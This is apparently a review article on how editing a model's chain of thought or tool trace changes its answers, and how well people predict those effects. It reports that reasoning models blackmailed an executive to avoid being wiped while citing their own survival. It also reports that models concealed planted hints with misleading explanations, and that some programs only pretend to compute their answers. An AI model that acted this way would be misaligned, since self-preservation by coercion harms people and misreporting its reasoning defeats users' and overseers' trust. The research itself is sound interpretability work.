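Here $p_{\text{with}}(a)$ is the share of continuations with *S* that end in answer *a*, and $p_{\text{without}}(a)$ is the share without it. Suppose that with *S*, 80% of continuations end in the right answer and 20% in one particular wrong answer, and that without *S*, the shares are 30% and 70%. The importance of *S* is then 0.58. If the shares without *S* were 75% and 25%, it would be only 0.007. The measure doesn't show direction, so a sentence that misleads the model can score as highly as one that helps it.

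Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten hard maths questions, with one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were more important than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Forcing the model to answer immediately had instead suggested that calculations had the largest effect.

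In one example, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In the thirteenth sentence of its reasoning, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of ending with the right answer rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal this increase, because it had not yet done the conversion.

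A wrong number could still change the answer, even though calculations scored low. When the model replaces "4 × 12 = 48" with a sentence of its own, it will usually still get to 48 another way, because the plan requires it. A user who changes the 48 to 46 is making a different kind of edit. The researchers also chose questions that the model got right only 25% to 75% of the time, and left out sentences that came after it had converged on an answer. Their results therefore describe reasoning whose outcome is still open, when a single sentence can affect it most.

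### Steps that come back

Deleting a step doesn't necessarily remove its content, because the model may write the same thing again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure how persistent a step is. They delete the sentence, have the model continue, and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they delete that sentence too and have the model continue from there. The number of rounds the content survives is its resilience.

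In one test scenario, a model manages a company's email and learns that an executive called Kyle will have it wiped at 5pm. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes blackmailed him. Their reasoning included statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

Removing self-preservation statements like that one hardly changed the outcome, although a reader would probably expect the blackmail to stop. These statements were also the least resilient kind, disappearing after about one to four rounds. To measure the effect of removing them, the researchers compared the original reasoning only with continuations in which the idea never reappeared. The divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, which is a shift of only 2 to 4 percentage points when two outcomes are about equally likely.

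Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence, though the method itself may account for part of this result. A continuation that never again contains a plan to blackmail Kyle is unlikely to end in blackmail, regardless of what the deleted sentence contributed. The finding about self-preservation is more informative, because a model could easily blackmail Kyle without mentioning its own survival.

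### Typed corrections and the model's own alternatives

Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if it would not have. They compared the two by inserting sentences that might deter a model from blackmail or, in a second set of tests, from whistleblowing. Some sentences expressed doubt, for example, while others raised ethical concerns or suggested an alternative.

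The off-policy sentences were handwritten or copied, either from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model generate many candidates at the chosen position and kept those with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on how often the models blackmailed or exposed someone. The on-policy sentences had larger effects in a more consistent direction, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour.

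The researchers also classified the text immediately around each insertion by whether the model continued as before, acknowledged the inserted sentence without changing its plan, or changed its plan. The table leaves out the second category and includes a similar test on maths problems.

| Inserted sentence and local effect | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, no effect | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
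| Handwritten, plan shift | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Model's own, no effect | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |
| Model's own, plan shift | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences shifted the plan almost as often as the model's own sentences did, but barely changed the final decision. The model apparently often changes course for a sentence or two and then returns to what it was doing. So a user who sees the model respond to a correction can't assume the answer will change.

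The same sentence in the same place would have the same effect whoever wrote it, because the model only has the text. The difference in effect between the researchers' sentences and the model's own must therefore come from the wording. In one example, the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" after the model noted that only Kyle could start the wipe, and the model carried on discussing Kyle's keycard. In another, the model had speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. Its own replacement sentence was "However, that's speculative", and it then turned to writing to the board about the risks of the wipe. The model's sentence is an objection to something specific it had just written, while the researchers' sentence could go almost anywhere.

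A correction that a user types into the reasoning is usually off-policy, meaning the model would have been unlikely to write it. If the answer stays the same, the original step may still have been important, and the correction may have been too vague or out of place to change the answer. Users with enough access can run a better test by regenerating the step several times and continuing from a version that has the intended meaning.

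Typed corrections may work better in maths, where handwritten sentences had no local effect only 9% of the time. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. That seems reasonable because "4 × 12 is 48" is relevant wherever the model has written 46.

### Hints planted in the reasoning

Handwritten text can also have a very large effect. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 queries for which one item, such as Einstein, almost always appeared, then inserted a hint into the reasoning telling the model to leave that item out.

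Each hint gave a reason for leaving out an item. For Einstein, the plausible hint was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name, and the extreme hint was that he was human and the model hated humans. The researchers had each model answer each query 100 times with no hint, 100 times with the plausible hint and 100 times with the extreme hint, for a total of 45,000 answers. They also asked the models why the item was missing. The table shows how often the item appeared and how often the model acknowledged the reason in the hint.

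| Model | Listed, no hint | Listed, plausible hint | Listed, extreme hint | Acknowledged, plausible | Acknowledged, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

These effects are compatible with the near-zero effects of handwritten sentences in the blackmail scenario. The hints specified what the answer should be, whereas "I'm not sure about this" doesn't specify what the model should do. The model could also easily drop one name from a subjective list of five because many others could replace it. So an off-policy edit isn't necessarily weak, and a direct instruction can work even when it is very unlike anything the model would write.

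When Hao and colleagues asked the models why the item was missing, they mostly gave reasons other than the one in the hint. A common reply was that the list favoured scientists whose contributions came mainly in the 20th century, which left out Einstein. A user who believed this would expect Einstein to reappear in a list of the greatest scientists in history, but the reason in the hint would exclude him from that list too.

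The setup gave the models some encouragement to hide the hint. In the paper's sample conversations, the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) says that the reasoning is private and that users can't see it without permission. The injected text says that leaving Einstein out is the model's own decision, not the user's request. In one sample, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about the follow-up question mentions its earlier hostility to humans, then plans a more acceptable explanation to give instead. The model clearly had access to the hint, but it might have been more open without the privacy instruction.

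The acknowledgement rates may also be too low. According to the method section, the researchers asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but they report 30,000 follow-ups, which is the total number of answers generated with a hint. If they asked every time, some of the questions were about items the model had listed. DeepSeek-R1 left the item out in only 56.4% of answers with a plausible hint, so its acknowledgement rate for real omissions could be as high as 63%. The same correction for extreme hints gives at most 7%, so that result hardly changes.

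The researchers also placed an extreme hint about Abraham Lincoln in different parts of the conversation. When the hint was in the user's message, DeepSeek-R1 left Lincoln out and its explanation cited the user's request. When the hint was in the reasoning, the model treated it as its own decision and gave an unrelated explanation. This is only a case study, but it suggests that a correction in an ordinary message may be easier to trace than one typed into the reasoning.

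Macar and colleagues also traced how a hint in the question affects the reasoning. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor favouring answer B, and picked 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They moved the first few sentences of each to a copy of the question that had no hint, and had the model continue. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

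The hint had therefore biased many small choices in the reasoning. One sign is that the word "Wait", which often introduces a self-correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Editing any one step would probably do little. Deleting the hint but keeping the reasoning wouldn't fully undo the hint's influence.

### Whether models notice the change

A model that notices an edit to its reasoning might ignore it, which would make the effect harder to predict. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four large open-weight models on science, general knowledge and maths questions. They altered half of the chains of thought and asked the models whether their reasoning had been changed. When the prompt warned of possible changes, accuracy was generally only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and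 without the warning it was no better than chance.

On two of the three datasets, most detection results were not significantly better than chance, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. The models were also no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. When told that one step had changed and asked which, they found a paraphrased or deleted step less than 10% of the time on the general knowledge questions. They found an inserted irrelevant step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, presumably because an irrelevant sentence stands out.

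Claude Opus 4.5 did better in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie games and blockbusters, and kept the questions on which a model always made the same choice. They then gave the model reasoning for the other option, cut off mid-sentence. Claude returned to its usual preference, or at least backed away from the new one, in 48.6% of cases.

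When asked in a follow-up question whether someone else had written any of its earlier text, Claude recognized about 35% of the altered cases and never flagged unaltered text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on altered and unaltered text, was 67.6%. With more revealing prompts, it recognized up to 95% of the altered cases.

Recognizing the edit and resisting it did not always go together. In about a quarter of cases, Claude returned to its own preference but said it had written all the text. In another 11%, it identified the edit but had followed it anyway. Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer.

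If an edited step has no effect on the answer, the model may have resisted the edit without mentioning it. This evidence is limited because nobody can edit the real chain of thought of hosted Claude models. The researchers instead wrote an imitation thinking block at the start of Claude's visible reply, and the model may recognize or resist this imitation more easily.

### When the answer is already settled

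Many reasoning steps have little effect because the model's answer is already fixed. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced models to answer before any reasoning and again after each sentence of it. On average, Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote another 760 tokens of reasoning after the last change.

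That average combines very different tasks. The table shows how often the forced answer never changed, after the researchers smoothed out brief flips.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 96.1% |
| Multiple-choice question | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 97.3% |
| Maths with a numeric answer | 23.5% | 14.6% |

A model can often choose the right tool as soon as it reads the request, so its choice depends little on the reasoning that follows. Few models can solve a long maths problem that way. They need to write down intermediate results and use them later, so changing one of those results can change the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found the same contrast between MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, and harder questions. The model's answer on MMLU was available from the start, long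 before a reader could identify it from the reasoning, while its answer on the harder questions emerged as it wrote out the steps.

Researchers have also found early decisions with other methods. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict from a model's activations, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. When they altered the activations to push the decision the other way, it flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning often justified the new decision, so a reader would have no sign that the decision came before the reasons.

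Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often move from short-lived guesses to a stable, confident answer in a single step. The later steps leave the probability of that answer unchanged, and cutting them shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine open-weight models settled on an answer with when the answer appeared in the text. The two often didn't match, most commonly because the model kept reasoning after it had settled.

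The steps that look most decisive may therefore be the least useful to edit. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates. When its reasoning contained the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was "no" 99% of the time, but writing that sentence had almost no effect on the decision because the earlier steps had already led to that answer. For one résumé, the sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by an average of 7.5 percentage points, one of the largest effects they list. The sentence reads like filler, but the researchers think it shifted the model's focus to the interview decision, which could call for a lower standard than hiring.

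As Bogdan and colleagues pointed out, forced answers can miss a step whose benefit comes later. They also show only what the model would answer from its own reasoning up to that point. Adding a new step may still change an answer even if cutting the remaining steps does not. For example, Einstein was on the list of scientists in over 99% of runs, but inserting a hint usually removed him.

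## How well people predict the effects of edits

Most of the predictors so far have been language models, which are cheap to run and can read thousands of explanations. But human users are usually the ones who have to guess what an edit will do. The few experiments with people suggest that explanations make them much more confident about a model's behaviour but only slightly better at predicting it, if at all.

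### Guessing GPT-4's answers

In the January 2026 study by Hong and Roth, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions from StrategyQA. They were students, from bachelor's to PhD level. Eighteen used language models heavily, and only two knew much about explainable AI.

The study used 50 questions, each with seven edited versions. Participants predicted GPT-4's answers to the edited versions twice, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its answer to the original question. The explanation was either a chain of thought or a post-hoc explanation. Each time, participants chose "yes" or "no", rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote a short justification. The instructions stressed that they should guess GPT-4's answer even if they thought it would be wrong.

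Models wrote three of the seven types of edit from a general instruction to write a follow-up question. The researchers designed the other four to change a question in a specific way. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, based on 100 questions for each type.

| Type of edit | Example | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added context | Is this animal a good pet, given that it is a large wild tiger? | 76 | 82 |
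| Substituted word | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car (originally "a car")? | 76 | 80 |
| Changed quantity | Do some birds fly (originally "all birds")? | 82 | 84 |
| Changed premise | Could Oscars replace bowling pins if they met the specifications for pins? | 36 | 40 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46 | 47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58 | 58 |
| All edits | | 61.4 | 63.4 |

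Overall accuracy was 2 points higher with explanations (a normalized gain of about 5%), or roughly 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth don't report how many predictions changed in each direction, but even 32 corrected and 18 made wrong would be only borderline evidence that the explanations helped. With more changes in both directions, a net gain of 14 could easily be due to chance. Their conclusion that explanations consistently improve people's accuracy is therefore too strong.

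The explanations made no real difference to how well people predicted the effects of edits written by models. One likely reason is that the models that wrote them had seen GPT-4's answer but not its explanation, so the explanation often had little to do with the new question, whereas Chen and colleagues had their models write edits to fit each explanation.

Some of the variation in accuracy between types of edit comes from how often the answer changed. Across the full dataset, the answer stayed the same for 60% to 65% of edits that added context, substituted a word or changed a quantity, and for about half of the other edits. Someone who always predicted "no change" would therefore have been right more often on those three types without understanding anything about the model.

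The 36% accuracy for changed premises is strange because it is well below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 wrote these edits under instructions to reverse the correct answer. Participants may have expected GPT-4 to change its answer when it didn't, or to keep its answer when it changed it. The published results don't show which of these happened.

With explanations, participants' confidence rose much more than their accuracy. Average confidence went from 3.21 to 4.38, on a scale where 3 meant "moderately confident" and 4 meant "confident", but participants still got over a third of the questions wrong.

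Part of this increase may be unrelated to the content of the explanations. Participants were seeing the questions for the second time, and no comparison group took a second look without an explanation. The guidelines also described the explanation as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", although the sample screen shows reasoning about the original question. Participants who took that description literally had good reason to feel confident.

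Participants' written justifications show how they used the explanations. One read that the National School Lunch Program provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible students and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether few students are guaranteed lunch. Hong and Roth found that explanations helped most when, as here, they stated a criterion that also applied to the edited question.

Explanations were less useful when the edit changed something they didn't cover. GPT-4 had explained that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", and the edit changed the conditions, so a participant couldn't tell whether the answer would still hold. An explanation could also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Hong and Roth quote a participant who noticed that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and who concluded that it would judge police officers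 to be in danger. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often each problem occurred.

### What model judges gained on the same task

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two model judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. The judges predicted the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. The table shows the judges' average gains in percentage points.

| Judge | With chains of thought | With post-hoc explanations |
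|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.9 | 15.6 |

These gains are far larger than the 2 points for people, but much of the difference comes from counting the judges' refusals to guess as errors. For example, when GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers, it guessed on 64% of the edited questions without explanations and 81% with chains of thought (averaged over the seven types of edit). If it had flipped a coin each time it refused, its gain would have been about 7 points instead of 16. That is still more than people gained, though the judge worked on the full dataset and people saw only 50 of the questions.

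The researchers also measured how often the judges repeated the model's original answer, but did not measure this for people. Explanations generally made the judges repeat it less often. On changed premises, GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated GPT-4's original answer about 20 points less often after reading a chain of thought and 24 points less often after a post-hoc explanation. GPT-4.1 repeated GPT-4's answers 2 to 10 points less often after reading explanations, across all types of edit.

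The drop was larger when GPT-4's original answer had been wrong, at 20 to 30 points on model-written edits. Hong and Roth see this as correcting a bias. But the judge's task is to predict GPT-4's answer, and if GPT-4 was wrong about the first question, it may well be wrong about the second. Predicting the same wrong answer is a mistake only if GPT-4 answers the second question differently.

People's justifications suggest that they also often expected the same answer when an edit looked minor. The guidelines may have encouraged this by listing "same conditions → same answer" as a typical pattern.

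Neither judge gained more from chains of thought than from post-hoc explanations, whereas Hong and Roth's June 2026 study found a large advantage for chains of thought. The difference is probably that chains of thought in the June study supplied facts from a hidden passage. StrategyQA has no hidden passage, and a capable judge already knows many of the relevant facts. The January prompts also produced similar text for both kinds of explanation, with reasons followed by the answer. Because refusals count as errors, both scores will also rise if both kinds of explanation make a judge more willing to guess.

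### When a model can stand in for a person

Researchers could use model judges to estimate how much explanations help users if the judges made the same predictions as people. Hong and Roth report that people and the model judge made the same prediction 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. These figures match the averages for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4.1, the stronger judge, agreed with people slightly less often, about 57% of the time on average both with and without explanations.

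On yes/no questions, two predictors who each say "yes" half the time at random will agree on 50% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With $p_e$ at 0.5, 60% agreement gives a kappa of 0.2, and 57% gives 0.14. The actual kappas depend on how often people and judges said "yes". The researchers don't specify whether they counted the judges' refusals as disagreements, which could make agreement look lower than it was.

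Chen and colleagues found much better agreement. The kappa between GPT-4 and their annotators was 0.49 on StrategyQA and 0.30 on the preference task, both close to the annotators' agreement with each other. The weaker model they tried did worse, with kappas of 0.34 on StrategyQA and 0.06 on the preference task.

Their annotators had a narrower task, which probably explains the difference. The annotators, who had scored at least 9 out of 11 on a qualification exam, judged only what the explanation implied. Hong and Roth's participants had to guess what the model would do, using any strategy they liked.

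A strong model can therefore reasonably replace trained annotators to work out what an explanation implies, if researchers have checked how well the two agree on the same task. It is a poor substitute for ordinary users when researchers want to know how accurately users will predict an edit's effect or how much they will trust their predictions. The model's gains better indicate how much useful information a capable reader could extract from the explanation. People might extract more from the structured profiles that Mayne and colleagues used than from StrategyQA explanations, but that study had no human predictors.

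### Which earlier step mattered

People have also tried to predict the effect of changing a chain of thought. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers could tell which earlier step a later one depended on, using a preregistered design and analysis plan.

They took chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 grade-school maths problems, and built each test question as follows:

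1. Choose a sentence in the reasoning as the target.
2. Delete one earlier sentence, keep all the others, and have the model write the target sentence again.
3. Have another model rate how similar the new sentence is to the original, and count the deleted sentence as influential only if the two are clearly different.
4. Offer readers one influential sentence and three that made no clear difference, and ask which one changed the target when deleted.

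As a hint, readers also saw the start of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion. The researchers never deleted the sentence right before the target, because the model would then just be rewriting the deleted sentence.

One problem says that James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, at 60 metres each, and asks for his weekly total. In the model's reasoning, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

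- **A:** The model notes that James is doing sprints.
- **B:** The model restates the problem, including the 60 metres.
- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- **D:** "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C. Without it, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". C contains no facts about James, but it seems to have affected how the model organized its work. Most readers would probably be drawn to B because it contains the information in the target, but the 60 metres are also in the problem, so the model still has them after B is deleted.

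The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the best performers earned a bonus. Each answered 50 questions. On average, they were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and participants with a background in science or technology did no better than the others.

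Accuracy differed greatly between the models. Participants were right 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than chance and suggests that Qwen3's reasoning drew them towards the wrong sentences. Even on the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract says 42%).

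### What the deletion test can and cannot measure

Deleting one sentence at a time can fail to show the effect of information that appears twice. In another problem from Levy and colleagues, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. The target sentence says that Charleston would have 4 times 20. Most participants chose the step that first gives the "four times" relation, but deleting it made no difference, perhaps because the model restates the relation just before the target.

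A careful reader could have noticed that repetition. But the correct answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep", which also appears in an earlier step and in the problem. Both facts were repeated, and a reader had no obvious way to tell which one mattered. If the researchers had deleted every mention of the "four times" relation, they might have found that it mattered too.

The models also used greedy decoding, always picking the highest-scoring token, so any change in the target comes from the deletion and not from random sampling. However, greedy decoding can make a tiny effect look large. If the model would begin its next sentence with "Wait" with probability 0.41 and "Therefore" with probability 0.40, deleting almost anything could reverse their order and produce a different sentence. Greedy decoding can also hide a large effect, because "Wait" is still the most likely token after a deletion lowers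 its probability from 0.95 to 0.55.

A problem about discounted glasses may be an example of this. After working out the total, the model wrote "Wait, is that right?", and most participants thought this depended on a calculation of the discount. The correct answer was the opening, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model stated the total instead of checking it. Levy and colleagues don't give the probabilities, so we can't tell whether the choice was close. Comparing many sampled continuations, as Bogdan and colleagues did, would show how much the deletion changed the model's behaviour.

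The easy problems also limit the result. Both models solved all 15 correctly, and the test covered only the next sentence. Deleting "let me break this down step by step" may have changed the order of the work without changing the total. On a harder problem, where the model needs its written intermediate results, readers might more easily see what a later step depends on. They might also struggle more, because the reasoning would be longer and less familiar.

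Users are more likely to change a step than to delete it. If someone changes "60 m" to "80 m" in the sprint example, the next sentence may be easier to predict than the effect of deleting a line of filler. The study is good evidence that readers can't identify a sentence's influence just from how relevant it looks, but it provides little evidence about how well they would predict the final answer after a deliberate correction.

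### Steps that seem to support the answer

A smaller study compared people's judgments with a different measure of influence. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, changed the model's weights to make it less likely to produce the information in one step. This process is called unlearning. They then asked the model for an answer without letting it reason first. If *M* is the original model, *M\** is the changed one and *y* is the original answer, the influence of the step is

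$$p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M^*)$$

If the probability of the original answer falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the step scores 0.6. The method changes the weights because a model can often reconstruct a fact deleted only from the text.

Fifteen volunteers, all master's or PhD students familiar with language technology, rated how well each of 100 highlighted steps supported the model's answer. Each step got one rating from 1 to 5. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the steps' measured influence, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. It rose to 0.27 after the researchers removed steps whose unlearning had made the original answer more likely.

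Tutek and colleagues conclude that the steps a model's answer depends on are not the ones people find plausible. But the volunteers did not predict what would happen without a given step. A step can strongly support an answer and still be unnecessary if the model has other grounds for that answer. For example, "penguins can't fly" strongly supports the answer that a penguin couldn't cross a canyon by air, but a model might reach the same answer from the fact that penguins have small wings.

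The choice of steps also makes the result harder to interpret. Unlearning lowered the probability of the original answer by more than 0.5 for 60 of the 100 steps, lowered it by 0.25 to 0.5 for 20, and raised it by at least 0.25 for the other 20. The researchers left out steps with smaller effects, so the study can't show whether people distinguish influential steps from steps that hardly matter. Because unlearning changes the model itself, the results also may not apply to a user who only changes the text.

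### Feeling able to predict a model

People may also feel that a model's reasoning is predictable when they have no evidence that they can predict it. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked people to rate four kinds of reasoning text, with a separate group of 25 participants for each kind. Participants read five examples of a question, an answer and the reasoning. They rated statements from 1 to 5, including one that they could anticipate the next steps or conclusions from earlier parts of the reasoning.

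DeepSeek-R1's raw chains of thought got the lowest ratings on every aspect of interpretability, averaging about 3.4. GPT-4o mini's summaries of them got 4.45 for predictability, and its own explanations got 4.29. The highest rating, 4.82, went to short texts that a program produced by extracting the relevant facts from the passage. The paper calls these figures medians, but they look more like averages. Participants also rated the raw chains of thought much more mentally demanding than the program's texts (4.65 versus 2.31).

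Participants gave the program's texts 4.86 for helping them understand why the model had reached its conclusion. The instructions presented the texts as an account of how the model had reached its answer, but a program had assembled them from the facts needed for the correct answer, so they didn't describe anything a model had done. Participants apparently took clear explanations of why the answer was right as explanations of how the model had reached it.

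Bhambri and colleagues never asked participants to predict an answer, so the ratings measure only a feeling of predictability. The ratings are still relevant to hosted chatbots, which often show a summary written by another model instead of the raw chain of thought. A summary is likely to make users feel that they follow the reasoning better. It could also help them predict the model's behaviour, for example by making the important reasons easier to find, but these ratings can't show whether it does.

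Levy and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.09) between how well participants expected to do and how well they did. In Hong and Roth's study, average confidence rose by more than a point while accuracy hardly changed. Neither result shows whether people can tell which of their predictions are reliable. That ability would be useful even if their average accuracy stayed the same.

For example, suppose a participant makes 100 predictions, rates their confidence as 5 for half of them and 4 for the other half, and gets 63 right. If 45 of the predictions rated 5 are right and only 18 of those rated 4 are, the participant can use the ratings to decide which predictions to check by running the model. If 32 and 31 are right, the ratings don't help with this. Average confidence is 4.5 in both cases. Hong and Roth collected a confidence rating with every prediction, so they could compare accuracy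 between ratings, but they report only the averages.

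## Tool traces: programs, calls and logs

When a chatbot runs a program or searches a database, the software around it can record what it ran and what came back in a tool trace. This trace can be a much better guide to the effects of edits than written reasoning, because a reader can work out what a program will do with a different number. But an edit to the question can also change which program the model writes and what it says about the result.

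### From the question to the answer

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, describe tool use with three formulas:

$$(\tau, c) = M_{\text{call}}(q, s, \mathcal{T}) \qquad z = \tau(c) \qquad y = M_{\text{resp}}(q, s, c, z)$$

The model *M* starts with the user's question *q*, the developer's instructions *s* and a list of available tools $\mathcal{T}$. It chooses a tool τ and writes a call *c* containing the tool's name and inputs. The tool returns a result *z*, and the model then writes the answer *y*. Many chatbots make several calls, adding each result to the model's input before the next one.

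Only the tool's run, $z = \tau(c)$, happens outside the model. If the tool is an ordinary program, this stage is deterministic, so the same call always gives the same result, but a tool that looks up today's exchange rate or draws random numbers may give different results. The model usually samples the rest, so on a second run it may choose another tool, write a different program or word the answer differently. Because the formula for *y* also contains *q*, the model can answer directly from the question without using the result.

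Suppose a user asks how much $5,000 will grow to in 10 years at 4% interest, and the model writes this program:

```
amount = 5000
rate = 0.04
years = 10
print(round(amount * (1 + rate) ** years, 2))
```

The program calculates 5000 × 1.04^10 and prints 7401.22. The table shows what three edits would do.

| Edit | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change the rate in the program to 0.05 | The interpreter runs the same formula | 8,144.47 |
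| Change "4%" to "5%" in the question | The model writes a program again and uses the same formula | 8,144.47 |
| Add "simple interest" to the question, still at 4% | The model writes a different formula, 5000 × (1 + 0.04 × 10) | 7,000 |

Anyone with a calculator can predict the result of changing the program. The result of changing the rate in the question is almost as easy to predict, because the model is unlikely to change the formula. If the question is changed to ask for simple interest, the old program supplies the amount, rate and number of years but not the new formula, so the reader has to know how simple interest works and expect the model to use the right formula.

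The program also shows that interest was added once a year, an assumption not stated in the question. A reader who notices this can predict that adding "compounded monthly" to the question will raise the result slightly (to 7,454.16). The model might not have mentioned this assumption if asked to explain its answer.

### Programs that calculate the answer

Researchers first had models write programs mainly to avoid arithmetic mistakes. In *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), the model turned a word problem into a Python program, which an interpreter then ran. With this method, OpenAI's Codex scored 15 percentage points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, than the much larger PaLM-540B did with a written chain of thought.

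In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) used a similar method to make the reasoning a true account of how the system reached its answer. Their model translates the question into code with plain-English comments, and a solver runs the code. When asked whether a pear would sink in water, for example, the model writes down the density of each, and the solver compares them. If a user raised the pear's density above the water's, the solver's output would be that the pear sinks.

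The solver's output is the final answer in this system, so the model can't reword or override it. The guarantee covers only the code. Nothing in the main experiments forces the comments to match the code, and editing only a comment would not change the answer. Lyu and colleagues also say that the translation stage is "still opaque", so the code doesn't explain why the model chose it. *Logic-LM* (2023), which translates logic problems for a solver, has the same limit, because its guarantee holds only if the model formulates the problem correctly. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter will run a program whether or not it is correct.

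Having a solver do the calculation greatly improved accuracy on maths. On GSM8K, Codex got 72.3% with the method of Lyu and colleagues and 63.3% with an ordinary chain of thought. When Lyu and colleagues removed the solver and had the model work out the result of its own code, accuracy fell by 50.8 points. On StrategyQA, where the hard part is often recalling facts, the method did worse than a chain of thought (63.0% against 72.5%).

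A program may also only appear to calculate its answer. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) describes models that work out a solution in their reasoning and then write a program that uses values from it. In the savings example, the last line might be `print(7401.22)`, so changing the rate would not affect the output. A subtler program does search for a solution, but in an order chosen so that it finds the model's earlier answer first. Before using a program to predict the effect of an edit, a reader should therefore check that the output depends on the value they want to change.

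### Physics engines, financial models and planners

Some tools simulate part of the world. A chatbot might call a physics engine to work out where a ball lands, or a financial model to estimate whether someone's savings will last through retirement. These domain simulators differ from the simulators in the next section, which forecast the chatbot's own answer.

Suppose a physics engine with no air resistance launches a ball from level ground at 20 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees. The ball lands about 40.8 metres away. At 25 metres per second, it would land about 63.7 metres away, because the distance rises with the square of the speed. If the user instead adds "into a strong headwind", the model has to switch on air resistance and set a wind speed. The original call doesn't show what speed it would set, or whether the engine can simulate wind.

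A trace may also omit default settings. For example, a call may contain only the speed and angle, while the engine's own files set gravity and air resistance. The trace then records the call accurately, but a reader can't predict the result from it without the engine's documentation.

Financial simulators often use random numbers too. If one simulates 10,000 random market histories and the money runs out in 20% of them, that figure has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. A small edit that moves it to 20.3% may have had no effect. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, makes each call repeatable and removes some of this noise from the comparison.

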